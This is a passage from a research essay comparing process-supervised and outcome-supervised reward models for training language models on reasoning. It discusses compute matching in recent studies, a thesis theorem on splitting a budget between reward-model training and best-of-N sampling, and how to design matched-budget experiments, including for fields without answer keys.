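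None of these studies combines human labels and compute in one total. Of the 2026 studies, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* comes closest. It tested a three-billion-parameter generator on 250 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The best run with a simple final-answer reward solved 70.8%, and the best run with scores from a seven-billion-parameter PRM solved 71.4%, a difference of three problems. On a shared automatic score for reasoning quality, the PRM-trained generator reached 0.761, compared with 0.780 for one trained on partial credit for answers.

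This near-tie came from training with only two samples per problem. A right-or-wrong reward therefore gave GRPO no signal at least half the time on average, which put outcome supervision at a disadvantage.

It is also unclear how closely total compute matched between the PRM and outcome runs. In the best final-answer run, 72% of compute went into updates and 28% into generating solutions. Processing those solutions with a PRM that has seven-thirds of the generator's parameters would add 65% to that run's compute and lower the share spent on updates to 44%, which is the share the study reports for the PRM runs. Yet the study's published training schedules depend only on the size of the generator and its trainable add-on. If the PRM runs followed the same schedules, they used about 1.65 times as much compute as the outcome runs.

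*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares Monte Carlo step rewards with outcome-only training at matched compute, using one GPU per run and about 1,320 GPU-hours in total. An earlier part of the study compared each reward's effect on the update with a reference. In the main training setup, close agreement with that reference was not enough to identify a reward that beat the study's declared margin. A matched-budget comparison should therefore measure accuracy after training rather than rely on how good the step labels look.

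The study's timings suggest that such a comparison is feasible for small models. A training run of 32 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes one to two GPU-hours. Comparing four trained methods at five budgets, each double the last, with ten runs per method at each budget, would take roughly 1,900 GPU-hours, excluding labelling, tuning and test-time sampling.

### A theoretical prediction to test

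*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from May 2026, contains a theorem on dividing a budget B between training a reward model and sampling solutions for best-of-N. The constraint is

c_train × T + c_infer × C = B

T is the number of labelled training examples, C the amount of test-time sampling, and the two constants are prices. More sampling raises the chance of success, but by less when the reward model makes more errors, and more training examples reduce those errors. For a PRM, the best division satisfies

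T / C = (c_infer / c_train) × d × n × ln C / (c × C^(1 − ε))

When the reward model's errors are the main limit, the best share of the budget B for training is proportional to n ln n / B with process supervision and to n² / (B ln n) with outcome supervision, where n is the number of steps per solution.

Both shares fall as 1/B, so training spending should barely grow with the budget, and nearly all extra money should go to sampling. An outcome-supervised team should spend a larger share on training than a process-supervised one, by a factor proportional to n/(ln n)², where n is the number of steps. Leaving aside constants that the theorem doesn't fix, this factor is 1.9 for 10 steps, 2.2 for 20 and 4.7 for 100. It stays between 1.8 and 2.3 from 4 to 20 steps, so testing how it changes with length requires much longer solutions than those in GSM8K.

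The theorem assumes that each step depends only on the current state of the reasoning, that generators can reach the same answers by different reasoning (the thesis's chain non-redundancy condition), and that every training example uses the same amount of the budget. The thesis gives no proof in the main text and lists none in its appendix. It also notes that d is around a billion for a model with eight billion parameters, which makes the underlying error bounds uninformative at practical training sizes. That leaves the shape of the relationship to test.

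The related prediction, that outcome supervision needs about n/ln n times as many examples, has some support. For MATH solutions averaging 14.3 steps, it gives a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for labelling mistakes, and the thesis measured 4.8. This ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to label each example. If both kinds of example took equal compute, process supervision would have a clear advantage, but labelling the steps of an eight-step solution by Monte Carlo takes up to 29 times as much sampling as labelling its outcome. Since n/ln n is only 3.8 for eight steps, at that upper limit process supervision would need about 7.5 times as much sampling compute to train an equally accurate reward model. A matched-budget study could test whether process supervision loses its advantage when a step-labelled example takes more than n/ln n times as much compute as an outcome-labelled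 one.

### What each result would mean

If process supervision led at every budget and every plausible exchange rate, step labels would be worth their cost on that kind of problem, and the 2023 result would hold once all costs were counted. The comparison would not explain why process supervision led. It also would not guarantee the same lead at budgets smaller than any tested, since the first step labels help little if the reward model has too few to learn from.

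If the two methods' curves cross, the better method depends on the budget, and the crossing point is the main finding. Outcome supervision could lead at small budgets because human step labels are expensive, then fall behind as more solutions to the same problems make its automatic labels increasingly redundant. Or process supervision could lead first because each step label carries more information, until there were enough of the cheaper outcome labels to catch up. The team should report the crossing point in GPU-hours, along with the exchange rate used for labeling costs and the number of problems solved, because changing either can move it.

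If the two methods reached equal accuracy but differed in trace error, as Kim and colleagues found in chess with automatic checks, accuracy would not help in choosing between them. Process supervision would then be worth paying for where people rely on the reasoning, as in teaching, but not where they use only the answer. The finding would be stronger evidence if the readers had judged errors that the training reward did not check.

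Process supervision might outperform outcome supervision when both methods have the same number of solutions, but not when the compute used to make step labels is counted. That would mean spending compute on step labels was no better than spending it on sampling more solutions. Yuan and colleagues' comparison suggests this is true of rollout labels. Such a result would not settle the question for human labels, which contain judgments that an answer key can't supply.

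### Fields without an answer key

A person must judge every legal argument or research plan, so outcome labels for these tasks take substantial human time. At the 278 seconds recorded for one PRM800K solution, judging the 683,000 solutions available to DeepMind's ORM would take about 53,000 hours. If Lightman and colleagues are right that an overall verdict takes as much effort as finding the first error, equal labelling hours would produce the same number of labelled solutions for both methods. OpenAI's small-scale experiment had similar conditions, and step labels did better.

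Some arms have to be dropped. Monte Carlo labels for an eight-step solution need 56 rollouts, which would take a person over four hours to judge at the same speed. Majority voting fails when no two answers are the same. A language model could judge instead, but its mistakes would affect every arm that used its judgments.

Process supervision can also miss failures. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it omits actions, gathers too little evidence or explores unproductively, even when no step is clearly wrong. A labeller who judges only the steps the agent took would approve all of them.

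Measurement is also harder without an answer key, because expert judgment has to replace final-answer error. The experts should not be the people who made the training labels, or a method could do well by learning their preferences. A team could first run the comparison on maths problems, hiding the answer key from the labellers and every method and using it only to score the results. That would objectively measure how much of the process advantage remains when training can't use the key.
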